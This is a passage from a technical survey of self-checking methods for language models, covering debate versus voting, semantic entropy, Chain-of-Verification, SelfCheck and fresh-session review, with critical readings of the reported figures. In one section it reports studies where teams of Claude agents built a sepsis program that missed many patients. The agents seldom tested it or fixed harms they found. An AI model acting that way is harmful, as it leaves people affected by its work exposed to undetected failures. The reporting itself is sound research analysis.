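In each round of debate, the agent reads n answers, including its own previous one, and adds 1 to the matching α for each. If every agent has the same p, the agent expects to read n × p correct answers. Since α₁ equals A × p, the expected value of p after the update is

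(A × p + n × p) / (A + n) = p.

On average, debate doesn't change an agent's chance of being right. That chance is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. It can still rise or fall in a particular debate, depending on which answers the agents give.

For example, suppose five agents choose between a right and a wrong answer, and each starts with α = (3, 2), which gives it a 60% chance of being right. If four of the first answers are right, every agent's chance rises to 70%. If only two are right, it falls to 50%. Averaged over all possible sets of first answers, the chance stays at 60%.

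A vote on the five agents' first answers is right 68.3% of the time. This is better than any single agent, because the vote can be right even when one or two agents err. A vote after one round of debate is right only 66.7% of the time, because the agents have all read the same answers by then and are more likely to err together.

### Where the model may fail

The proof requires that the average p among the answers an agent reads equal the agent's own p. This holds for identical agents that all read one another's answers, but it can fail when agents differ or read different answers. Choi and colleagues extend the result to mixed groups by tracking a collective measure instead of each agent's belief.

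A more serious limitation is that the mathematical model counts answers but leaves out the reasons given for them. The usual argument for debate is that a good reason can expose an error, so a right answer with a sound explanation should persuade more agents than a wrong answer with a flawed one. In that case p would tend to rise, but it would fall if wrong answers came with more persuasive explanations. The mathematics cannot show which happens with real language models.

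Adding more agents makes a vote more reliable if the right answer is each agent's most likely answer. But when copies of a model favour the same wrong answer, adding more copies makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

Choi and colleagues' experiments broadly support their conclusion. Across seven test sets, a single Qwen2.5-7B agent averaged 72.1%, a vote among five agents averaged 76.9%, and the best of nine debate set-ups averaged 73.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. The agents' average individual accuracy stayed roughly the same from round to round.

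Much of Qwen's gap between voting and debate comes from simple arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time before debate and 76% after two rounds. Without that set, voting averaged 73.2% and the same debate design 73.4%. With Llama, voting still beat debate when arithmetic was left out. Debate also beat voting on some individual sets, including professional medicine for Qwen. When the agents on that set had different personas, voting scored 82.4% and the best debate 84.2%.

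Another experiment changed how agents updated their answers. When agents kept any correct answer they reached, Qwen's average rose to about 83%, but this method requires an answer key. A practical version, in which agents copied the majority answer 30% of the time, averaged 76.3% after two rounds, which was better than ordinary debate but slightly below a vote on the first answers.

### Debate and voting with equal numbers of calls

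Debate scored higher than voting in *MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025), which tested GPT-4o on working out attributes of 1,610 products, such as the shape of a pendant, from a picture and a title. A single run scored 85.7%, a vote over ten runs 86.7%, and a five-round debate between two copies 87.9%. The vote and the debate both used ten model calls per product. Debate might suit this task because one copy can point to a detail in the picture that the other overlooked.

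However, the 87.9% matches the average of the best round for each of the five product categories, not the score of a five-round debate. Picking the best rounds requires knowing the right answers. The paper's more detailed results give the five-round debate 86.8% overall, although its category scores average 87.2%, so the debate's lead over voting is between 0.1 and 0.5 points.

Debate compares better with voting when it stops after the second round, where it scored 87.4% with four calls, 0.7 points more than the ten-call vote. But the lead is modest, because debate scores varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Each debate call is also longer, because it includes earlier answers. Using more agents did not help. Two-round debates with three to five agents scored between 85.2% and 86.8%.

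Extra rounds can do harm if agents copy one another's mistakes. In GPT-4o's debates, most answer changes came in the second round, and by the third, more changes made answers worse than better.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) measured this pressure to conform more directly. Its agents solved puzzles in which each character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies, or a spy who may do either. The agents discussed one character at a time and could then revise their answers. Agents that began in a correct majority were still right after the discussion more than 97% of the time. Those that began in a wrong majority corrected themselves in only 3.6% to 34.4% of cases, with stronger models at the upper end.

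Even so, debate raised the share of puzzles the team solved completely from 17% to 69% for puzzles with four characters, and from 3% to 36% for those with eight. These gains suggest that discussion can help, but they are weak evidence about copies of one model. The standard team combined three models of different strengths, so a strong agent could correct weaker ones, and a supervising model could break ties. Debate also had the agents work through the puzzle one character at a time, which might help even without discussion. In teams of three copies of a weak model, changing the order or length of the debate made almost no difference.

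### Naming one agent responsible

Agents in a debate all work on the same question, but in software projects copies of a model often have different jobs, and an error may survive because no copy is assigned to check for it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found across 12 tasks that teams could behave less ethically than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

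In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team scored 59 points lower than the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and one to five points for the other two models.

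Another Claude model read the transcripts to find out what the agents checked. In teams, it was less common for any agent to run the finished program on real data or discover that it missed patients. Agents in teams were also less likely to try to fix a problem they discovered. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

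They then had the manager name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to edit any file. In other versions, the manager wrote a safety document for all the coders, or the agents shared a group chat. A second task was to build a news recommender that would attract views without spreading misinformation. The table shows how many points each arrangement added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the five models.

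| | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

On the sepsis task, naming a lead raised the average team to the level of a single agent, though it did not help every model. Telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, even though they, like the lead, had permission to fix problems anywhere in the system. Asking reviewers to look for safety problems did not reliably close it either. This suggests that making safety one agent's job mattered more than mentioning it.

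The transcripts support this explanation for the sepsis task. The lead's advantage shrank from 26 points to 6 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. But they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so this does not prove that the behaviours caused the improvement. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's final score, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

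On the recommender task, assigning a lead made almost no difference by itself. Agents in ordinary teams discovered harm in about 7% of runs on that task, compared with 27% on the sepsis task, and differences in testing and fixing explained little of the gap between teams and single agents.

Where the safety lead helped, the role seems to have shifted the check from whether one part was finished to whether the whole program worked. The lead could test this by running the program on patient records, so the improvement came partly from outside evidence, which a model that only rereads its own answer lacks.

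## Why a consistent answer can still be false

Without outside evidence, a model can only compare an answer with other things it generates. Cross-examination does this, as do sub-questions and repeated sampling, and all of them treat a contradiction as a sign of error. The argument behind them has three premises:

1. If a claim is false, it conflicts with something else the model will say.
2. The questions bring that conflict out.
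3. The checker recognizes it.

If all three premises usually hold, the check catches most false claims, so a claim that passes is probably true. Cohen and colleagues rely on the first premise when they assume that a false claim will probably contradict the model's other claims.

True claims must also survive more often than false ones. Suppose a share π of all claims are true, and that true claims survive the check at rate t and false ones at rate f. The share of surviving claims that are true is then

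πt / (πt + (1 − π)f),

which is higher than π only if t is higher than f. True claims can fail because a contradiction shows that at least one of two statements is false, but not which one. That is how GPT-3's true claim about Cristiano Ronaldo's transfer came to be rejected: the false statement was an answer it gave under questioning.

### Eight corners on an octahedron

In one of Cohen and colleagues' examinations, the model produced the claim that an octahedron has eight vertices, or corners. It has six. When the examiner asked how many vertices an octahedron has, the model again answered eight and added that three edges meet at each one. That describes a cube, since four edges meet at each vertex of an octahedron. The added detail was also false, but it was consistent with the claim, so this question produced no contradiction.

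Other questions might have worked better, but not necessarily one about the number of edges. A solid with eight corners and three edges at each corner has 12 edges, since every edge joins two corners. An octahedron also has 12 edges, so even a correct answer would have fitted the false claim that it has eight corners.

If the examiner had asked about faces, the model might well have answered eight, which is correct and is the number the name "octahedron" refers to. That would have created a conflict, because in any convex solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2, but here 8 − 12 + 8 = 4. The second premise fails if the examiner never asks about faces, because the conflict stays hidden. The third premise fails if the examiner asks but does not detect that the numbers are incompatible.

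### Wrong answers under questioning

Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and recorded how often the examinee gave at least one wrong answer during questioning. Their findings suggest that cases like the octahedron are common.

| Claim and verdict | Examinations with a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| False claim, accepted | about 80% |
| False claim, rejected | about 50% |
| True claim, rejected | 45% |
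| True claim, any verdict | about 14% |

In roughly 20% of the accepted false claims, the examinee gave no wrong answers. Either the questions didn't address the error or the examiner missed the conflict, so the second or third premise failed. These percentages are rough because only 48 of the 96 examinations ended in the wrong verdict, and in some of those the examiner rejected a true claim.

Wrong answers also appeared in half of the examinations that caught a false claim, so they do not always prevent the examiner from catching it. A wrong answer can contradict the claim as easily as support it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that when the examiner missed an error, the model may have learned many false facts that are "mutually consistent". This would explain the pattern, but they report only whether answers were wrong, not whether they agreed with the claim.

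### Errors that repeat every time

The simplest way to look for a contradiction is to ask the same question again. Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if this never produces a different answer. Let r₀ be the model's answer at temperature zero, and let r₁, ..., r_k be k further answers sampled at a higher temperature. Then r₀ is a self-consistent error if it is wrong and

r₁ ≡ r₂ ≡ ... ≡ r_k ≡ r₀,

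where ≡ means "has the same meaning as". Tan and colleagues took 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. They treated two answers as equivalent if each entailed the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. They called every other wrong answer an inconsistent error.

The definition is strict, since a single different answer among the 15 makes an error inconsistent. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all 15 samples will match in only 46% of cases. The fairly low temperature makes the samples more alike, so more errors count as consistent.

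An error can pass this test and still conflict with the model's answers to other questions, as might have happened with the octahedron's number of faces. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) therefore separates errors that persist whatever the prompt from "semantic illusions", which a model makes even though it can answer the same question, or an equivalent one, correctly. It calls the persistent errors "confabulations", but the best-known work on repeated sampling uses that word for errors that change from one sample to the next.

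### Semantic entropy

That work is by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. One of their examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D, though the prompt was the same each time. Semantic entropy measures this kind of variation in three steps:

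1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. Group the answers that entail each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread among them.

If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p_k log p_k.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. If six answers say that an octahedron has eight corners and four say it has six, the entropy is 0.67 (using natural logarithms). Ten answers with different meanings give the maximum, 2.30. This version only counts answers, while the standard one also uses the probabilities the model gave them. The two versions performed about equally well.

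Semantic entropy relies on a version of the first premise, that a model's false answers tend to conflict with one another. It isn't strictly self-examination, because no one asks the model for a verdict and a different model can group the answers. It also depends on grouping the answers sensibly. When LLaMA 2 dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

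Tan and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy and other signals distinguish right answers from each kind of error. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12B Mistral model. The table shows AUROC for Llama on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
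| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across all four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Much of this drop follows from the definition of a self-consistent error. An error that always has the same meaning has an entropy of about zero, while correct answers sometimes vary, so semantic entropy can rank these errors as more trustworthy than correct answers.

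The drop in P(True)'s AUROC is more informative, because P(True) scores a single answer without comparing samples. The drop occurred in all eight combinations of model and question set. Models were therefore worse at detecting their self-consistent errors even when asked about them directly, although P(True) still did better than guessing.

### Larger and newer models

Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters for Qwen2.5 and 1 to 70 billion for Llama 3.1 and 3.2. On SciQ and TriviaQA, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

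Semantic entropy has also done poorly on newer models. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested it on seven datasets, including trivia, financial summaries and handwritten cheques. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.62. The share of wrong answers for which every sample fell into the same group ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on the financial summaries.

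Some of those groups probably mixed different answers. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), which barely change when a digit on a cheque changes. A variant that measures degrees of similarity instead of forming groups raised GPT-5.4's AUROC from 0.50 to 0.77 on the cheques and from 0.49 to 0.75 on the summaries. So the samples contained some useful disagreement that was lost in the grouping.

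Tan and colleagues do not settle what causes self-consistent errors, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. Newer work supports a role for post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51, about chance, on their instruction-tuned versions. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) finds that the share of questions for which all sampled answers had the same meaning rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after fine-tuning on example responses, then to 4.0% after training on preferences between responses. These shares are small, but the figure was 40% in Liu's main test, on TruthfulQA.

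Reasoning before answering also seems to make errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8B model on GPQA Diamond, the probability rose from 65% to 77%. But the models also made fewer errors when they reasoned, so this does not mean reasoning made them less reliable.

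### The case for looking for contradictions anyway

Asking a model the same question several times can expose guesses, even though the model learns nothing new and the check misses other kinds of error. A model with no settled answer may give a different one each time. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, LLaMA 2 said at different times that it regulates cell movement, a step in cell division, or fat metabolism. Guesses make up a real share of models' errors, so the check is still useful.

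Farquhar and colleagues conclude that arbitrary errors, which vary from one sampled answer to the next, were a principal category of error, but their evidence is indirect. They tested semantic entropy on every kind of error, including consistent ones it cannot catch. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) with worked examples and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. They based their conclusion on semantic entropy outperforming these methods, which could in principle catch both kinds of error. But the other methods may have been weak, and the models (LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral) date from 2023.

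Later results are similar on some tasks. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested an on-device Apple model whose stated confidence averages about 99%. Comparing five samples beat the best single-answer signal by 0.19 in AUROC on TriviaQA and by 0.11 on grade-school mathematics. In Althoubi's tests on competition mathematics, agreement among eight samples had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96, with or without reasoning.

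These high scores are compatible with the low ones for GPT-5.4, because AUROC depends on the mix of errors. If a share s of errors are self-consistent and the right answers are the same in both comparisons, then

overall AUROC = s × (AUROC on self-consistent errors) + (1 − s) × (AUROC on inconsistent errors).

For Llama, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on other errors. Its overall AUROC would therefore be 0.78 if a quarter of the errors were self-consistent, and 0.57 if three quarters were.

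### What a pass means

A claim passes when the checker finds no contradiction in the answers it collected. Passing is evidence that the model was not guessing. This evidence supports the claim more strongly when more of the model's errors are guesses.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 200 are wrong. For simplicity, every wrong answer is either a guess or a self-consistent error. A check rejects 90% of the guesses, 10% of the self-consistent errors and 5% of the right answers.

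| | Mostly guesses | Mostly self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guesses | 150 | 50 |
| Self-consistent errors | 50 | 150 |
| Wrong answers passed | 60 | 140 |
| Right answers passed | 760 | 760 |
| Right answers among those passed | 92.7% | 84.4% |

The model's accuracy and the check are the same in both columns, but passing the check is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct in the second. Even in the first column, 45 of the 60 wrong answers that pass are self-consistent errors, so running the same check again would do little to remove the remaining errors.

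Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar contrast in real models. Fifty-three people in a graduate course ran OpenAI models 50 times on each question. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time overall and 52% of the time when at least 80% of its samples agreed, so strong agreement was almost no help in judging whether an answer was right. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, accuracy was 58% overall and 72% at the same level of agreement.

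Some of that agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the questions and sampled again. GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content across the different orders in only 56% of cases, and GPT-4.1 mini's in 35%. Asking each question 50 times with the options in the same order had not revealed these conflicts.

A model's consistency is also a poor reason to trust it over another model. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied medical concepts across related prompts. After adjusting for medical benchmark scores, more consistent models were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes would be.

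## Hiding the first answer from the checker

Asking a model the same question again can reveal that its first answer was a guess, but only if the model works out the answer again from scratch. If the first answer is still in the context, the model may just repeat it. In cross-examination, for example, the model being questioned could see its own claim throughout the questioning. Other methods hide the first answer, or draft, for at least part of the check.

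There are two ways to make a check independent of the draft. One is to hide the answer, so the model has to work it out again. The other is to show the answer but hide the conversation that produced it, including the user's instructions and any reasoning the model wrote.

Hiding the first answer doesn't make the checker's errors independent of the generator's. If they were independent, the checker would be equally likely to err on questions the generator got right and on those it got wrong. But the checker has the same weights, so it tends to err on the same questions. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of error on each of 800 easy questions and an 80% chance on each of 200 hard ones. On average, it gets 200 of the 1,000 wrong. If it answers all 1,000 again in fresh contexts, it will get about 130 of those 200 wrong a second time (800 × 0.05² + 200 × 0.8²), or 65%. With independent errors, it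 would get 20% of them wrong again.

Hiding the first answer can prevent only the errors that come from reading it. The models in Tan and colleagues' tests could not see their other samples, yet they repeated some errors 15 times out of 15.

### What a visible draft does

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a wrong draft affects a new attempt. They gave 11 models problems together with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to verify each solution before writing their own. The wrong solutions came from three open models that did well on the task, and the researchers chose problems that those models solved only some of the time.

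On questions from GPQA Diamond, one wrong draft cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 58% to 36%. The strongest models lost much less accuracy. GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82% on one set of competition problems and by less than a percentage point on another.

Accuracy dropped on most tasks even when the prompt labeled the draft as wrong. In the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, solutions the models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were also closer to it in structure than solutions they wrote without seeing it. When the models themselves judged a draft to be wrong, Nvidia's Nemotron models recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the smaller GPT-OSS-20B did not. GPT-OSS-20B also became less accurate as it repeatedly revised its own drafts, while a majority vote over separate solutions became more accurate.

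These experiments tested how well models solve problems, not how well they judge answers, and correct drafts generally helped. But they show a risk for any check in which the model redoes the work while it can see the draft. *VisualTrust* (2026) found a similar effect on questions about videos with misleading on-screen claims. Its method has a second reader answer from a version of the video with selected content hidden. With Qwen3.5-Plus, accuracy on the misleading claims was 8.8 points lower when this reader also received the first reader's report and the choice of what to hide.

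### Chain-of-Verification

The best-known method that hides the draft is Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, designed to remove false statements from factual answers. It has four steps:

1. **Draft.** The model answers the user's question as usual.
2. **Plan.** It reads the draft and writes questions that test the facts in it.
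3. **Answer.** It answers those questions.
4. **Revise.** It reads the draft alongside the new answers and writes a corrected response.

In one example, a user asks for politicians born in New York City. ChatGPT's draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others. The answers to the verification questions give their birthplaces as Chicago, Queens (part of New York City) and Boston. The revised list keeps Trump and drops Clinton and Bloomberg.

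ChatGPT listed Clinton and Bloomberg again when the researchers reworded the request, so asking for another list would have missed these errors. It did better when they asked about each person separately, because it could produce the right birthplaces but had not used them when writing the list.

The variants of the method differ in what the model can see when it answers the verification questions:

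| Variant | What the model sees when answering |
|---|---|
| Joint | The draft, the questions and its answers so far, all in one prompt |
| Two-step | All the questions, but not the draft |
| Factored | One question at a time, without the draft |
| Factor + revise | As in factored, but a separate prompt then compares each answer with the draft |

Even in the factored variant, the draft is hidden from the model only while it answers the questions. The model needs to see the draft to plan the questions and, later, to revise the draft.

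A question can also reveal what the draft claims. ChatGPT correctly answered Washington, D.C., when asked where John F. Kennedy Jr. was born, but said yes when asked whether he was born in Boston. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore preferred open questions to yes-or-no ones. On one set of lists, 22% of the final items were right with open questions, compared with 19% with yes-or-no questions.

### What hiding the draft added

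Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on Llama 65B, a Meta model from early 2023. It had no instruction training, so every prompt included worked examples. For lists, the table shows the share of items that were right, and for biographies, the share of facts that an automatic fact-checker supported.

| | No check | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor + revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% | not tested |
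| Lists from Wikipedia categories | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% | not tested |
| Questions with several answers (F1) | 39 | 46 | not tested | 48 | not tested |
| Biographies | 55.9% | 60.8% | not tested | 63.7% | 71.4% |

Every variant that hid the draft did better than the joint variant, which left it in view, though often by only a few points. On biographies, the joint variant added 4.9 points and the factored variant, which hid the draft, added another 2.9. Explicitly comparing each answer with the draft added 7.7 more, so missed contradictions seem to have been a bigger problem than copying from the draft.

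The results are inconclusive on whether answering each question separately helps. The two-step variant did better on one set of lists, and the factored variant did slightly better on the other, with a printed score of 22% against 21%. But the paper's counts of right and wrong items for that second set imply 25% for factored and 49% for two-step.

Some of the improvement came from shorter answers. In the lists of people, the two-step variant removed 77% of the wrong names but also 36% of the right ones. In the biographies, the number of supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8 per biography, while the number of unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

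### Redoing one step of a solution

In a mathematical solution, each step depends on earlier ones, so it is harder to turn the solution into separate factual questions. SelfCheck, the method that Miao and colleagues developed for this case, checks each step with four separate prompts:

1. **Extract the target.** The model reads the solution up to that step and describes in one sentence what the step does.
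2. **Gather information.** It picks out the earlier steps and parts of the problem that the step relies on.
3. **Redo the step.** In a new context, it carries out the step from the target and the gathered information, without seeing the original version.
4. **Compare.** It reads both versions and decides whether the new one supports the original, contradicts it, or is not directly related to it.

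In one example, the problem is to find the area inside a curve. The solution correctly reaches the equation x² + y² = 6x, then wrongly rewrites it as (x − 3/2)² + y² = 9/4. To check this step, the model works only from the previous equation and the target, which is to complete the square and so put the equation into the standard form for a circle. It gets (x − 3)² + y² = 9, a circle with a radius of 3 instead of 3/2, so the comparison step marks the two results as contradictory. The original answer was 9π/4, a quarter of the correct area.

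SelfCheck then combines the comparisons into a confidence score for the whole solution. If c steps were contradicted and u had an unrelated result, the score is

w = 2 / (1 + e^(c + 0.3u)).

The score is 1 if the new version supports every step. One contradiction lowers it to 0.54, two lower it to 0.24, and one unrelated result lowers it to 0.85. Supported steps do not raise the score, so longer solutions have no advantage.

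### How well SelfCheck worked

Miao and colleagues compared SelfCheck with simpler checks on 100 questions from MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems, using GPT-3.5. They scored each checker by averaging the share of right solutions it accepted and the share of wrong ones it rejected, so a checker that accepts everything scores 50%.

| Check | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge the whole solution at once | 55.0% |
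| Judge each step, with all earlier steps in view | 57.2% |
| Judge each step, with only the gathered information | 63.1% |
| Redo each step unseen and compare (SelfCheck) | 66.7% |

Narrowing the information added 5.9 points, and redoing the step without seeing the original added 3.6. As with Chain-of-Verification, hiding the original accounted for only part of the improvement. However, 100 questions are too few to measure such differences precisely.

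The confidence score can also help choose between solutions. In one test, the researchers generated two solutions per question and weighted each solution's vote by its score. When two solutions disagree, an ordinary vote chooses at random, so this tests whether SelfCheck can pick the right one. With GPT-3.5 as both generator and checker, weighting raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points on three sets of mathematics problems. With GPT-4 in both roles, it raised accuracy by 2.6 points on MathQA and 3.4 on competition problems, but made no improvement on the grade-school set GSM8K.

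GPT-3.5 was better than GPT-4 at checking GPT-4's solutions on GSM8K, where it raised accuracy by one point. Miao and colleagues suggest that a different model's errors overlap less with the generator's. But only about 41 of the 500 questions had exactly one correct solution among GPT-4's two, so the difference reflects only a handful of cases.

SelfCheck is also expensive. The solution in the circle example has eight steps, so checking it takes at least 32 model calls.

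### A newer comparison

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, compared checking with the full response in view against checking by separate questions. They tested eight open models on 540 problems in mathematics, science and commonsense reasoning.

In the full-view check, the model read its solution and judged it. In the other check, which follows Chain-of-Verification, the model read the solution and wrote up to five questions about it. It answered each question in a separate call that included the problem but not the solution, then judged the solution against those answers.

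The researchers also measured how the checks affected revision, using a method called Thought-ICS. The model writes its solution one step at a time. If it judges the solution wrong, it identifies the first faulty step, and the program deletes that step and everything after it. The model then continues from the remaining steps. In the version shown here, it can also read the explanations from its check.

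In the table, specificity is the share of right answers accepted, or one minus the false rejection rate. The last column shows how many points revision added to accuracy. Each cell gives the full-view result first, then the result with separate questions.

| Model | Recall | Specificity | Gain from revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3B | 77% / 54% | 43% / 76% | −2.2 / −0.4 |
| LLaMA-8B | 59% / 76% | 77% / 68% | 0.2 / 1.5 |
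| LLaMA-70B | 42% / 43% | 91% / 93% | 0.6 / 3.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 15% / 35% | 95% / 90% | 0.6 / 0.0 |
| Qwen-14B | 21% / 52% | 97% / 90% | 0.6 / 1.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 43% / 46% | 95% / 92% | 0.7 / 3.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85% / 79% | 89% / 91% | 19.6 / 15.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88% / 85% | 92% / 96% | 22.0 / 22.2 |
| All models | 55% / 59% | 89% / 89% | 5.3 / 6.1 |

With separate questions, the models overall caught slightly more errors than with the full response in view, without rejecting more right answers, but they still passed 41% of the wrong ones. The improvement was largest for some of the weaker checkers. Qwen-14B's recall more than doubled, while its specificity fell by only seven points. GPT-OSS-20B, however, caught fewer errors with separate questions.

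Separate questions also had uneven effects on revision. They clearly helped LLaMA-70B and Qwen-32B and clearly hurt GPT-OSS-20B. For the other five models, the difference could be due to chance. Qwen-32B gained three points even though its verdicts hardly improved, which suggests that the answers gave it more useful material for the revision.

The GPT-OSS models gained far more from revision than the others under either check. The researchers had them write their solutions without the hidden reasoning these models normally do first. If the checks and revisions allowed such reasoning, part of the gain may come from the extra reasoning.

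The LLaMA and Qwen models gained at most 3.9 points from revision when they judged their own answers. When an answer key identified the wrong solutions for them, the same procedure, without the added explanations, gained 15 to 31 points. This comparison overstates the benefit of accurate verdicts, because the process with the answer key ends as soon as the model reaches the right answer, even by luck. Still, the models' unreliable verdicts were a large part of the reason they gained so little on their own.

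### Verdicts over repeated rounds

Thought-ICS checks each revised solution again until one passes or it reaches the round limit. When the models could see the full response, they flagged a growing share of the wrong solutions in later rounds, but they also rejected far more of the right ones. Recall, the share of wrong solutions flagged, was 55% on the first check and 75.7% over all rounds. Specificity, the share of right solutions accepted, was 89% on the first check and 74.9% over all rounds.

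Part of this shift would happen even if the checker's standard stayed the same. Solutions that pass leave the process, including the wrong ones that look right to the checker. The right solutions that remain are often ones the checker has already misjudged.

Samanta and colleagues found that the procedure corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong solutions and spoiled 3.9% of the initially right ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy if fewer than about 73% of the initial solutions are right and lowers it if more are.

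### Reviewing in a fresh session

A checker can also read the whole answer without seeing the conversation that led to it. To do this by hand, a user only has to paste the answer into a new chat and ask for a review.

Hiding the first answer may help, because models can carry errors forward from their earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a user asked for code that used one method of analysing data, then asked for a different method. With its earlier reply in the context, the model copied over a setting that caused a bug, but it wrote correct code when that reply was removed. Removing the entire conversation, however, made replies much worse in general, so a checker may still need the user's request.

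In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested fresh-session reviews with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each received five planted errors, 150 in total, such as one that made code count Saturdays as business days. Song compared four kinds of review, aiming for three runs of each, and counted a finding as correct if it matched a planted error.

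| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, artifact and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a fresh session worked significantly better than reviewing a second time in the same session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than reviewing once in the same session (p = 0.26). It also did better than reviewing in a fresh session that included the original request, though that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.057). So the experiment supports using a fresh session for a second review, but it does not show that a user who wants only one review should start a new session. All four kinds of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

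These are corrected figures. The first version of the paper reported that a fresh session beat all three alternatives, based on tests of the first run alone. The fresh session's F1 was 37.2% in that run but 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two, and it did not come first in either.

A more serious problem is that the result files contain reviews transcribed by the session that ran the experiment, not the model's raw output. For one run of the single same-session review, 92% of the findings appear word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song could not confirm that they were the model's own findings and excluded the run. Including it would have made the fresh session's lead over every alternative significant. The remaining runs have no raw output either, so nobody can verify them.

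The reviews also differed in language. The artifacts and the same-session reviews were in Korean, but the fresh sessions replied in English. The model may review better in English, which would favour the fresh sessions. But the scoring program matched keywords against Korean descriptions of the errors, which would disadvantage the fresh sessions. Same-session reviews also presented the artifact as the model's own work, which might make a model more lenient regardless of what else the conversation contains.

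## How models judge text presented as their own

When an answer is moved to a fresh session, the model loses the earlier conversation and the answer no longer appears to be its own work. Song's reviews could not separate these two effects. Other experiments keep the text the same and change only whether it appears in the model's turn or the user's, so the content of the text cannot explain a change in the verdict.

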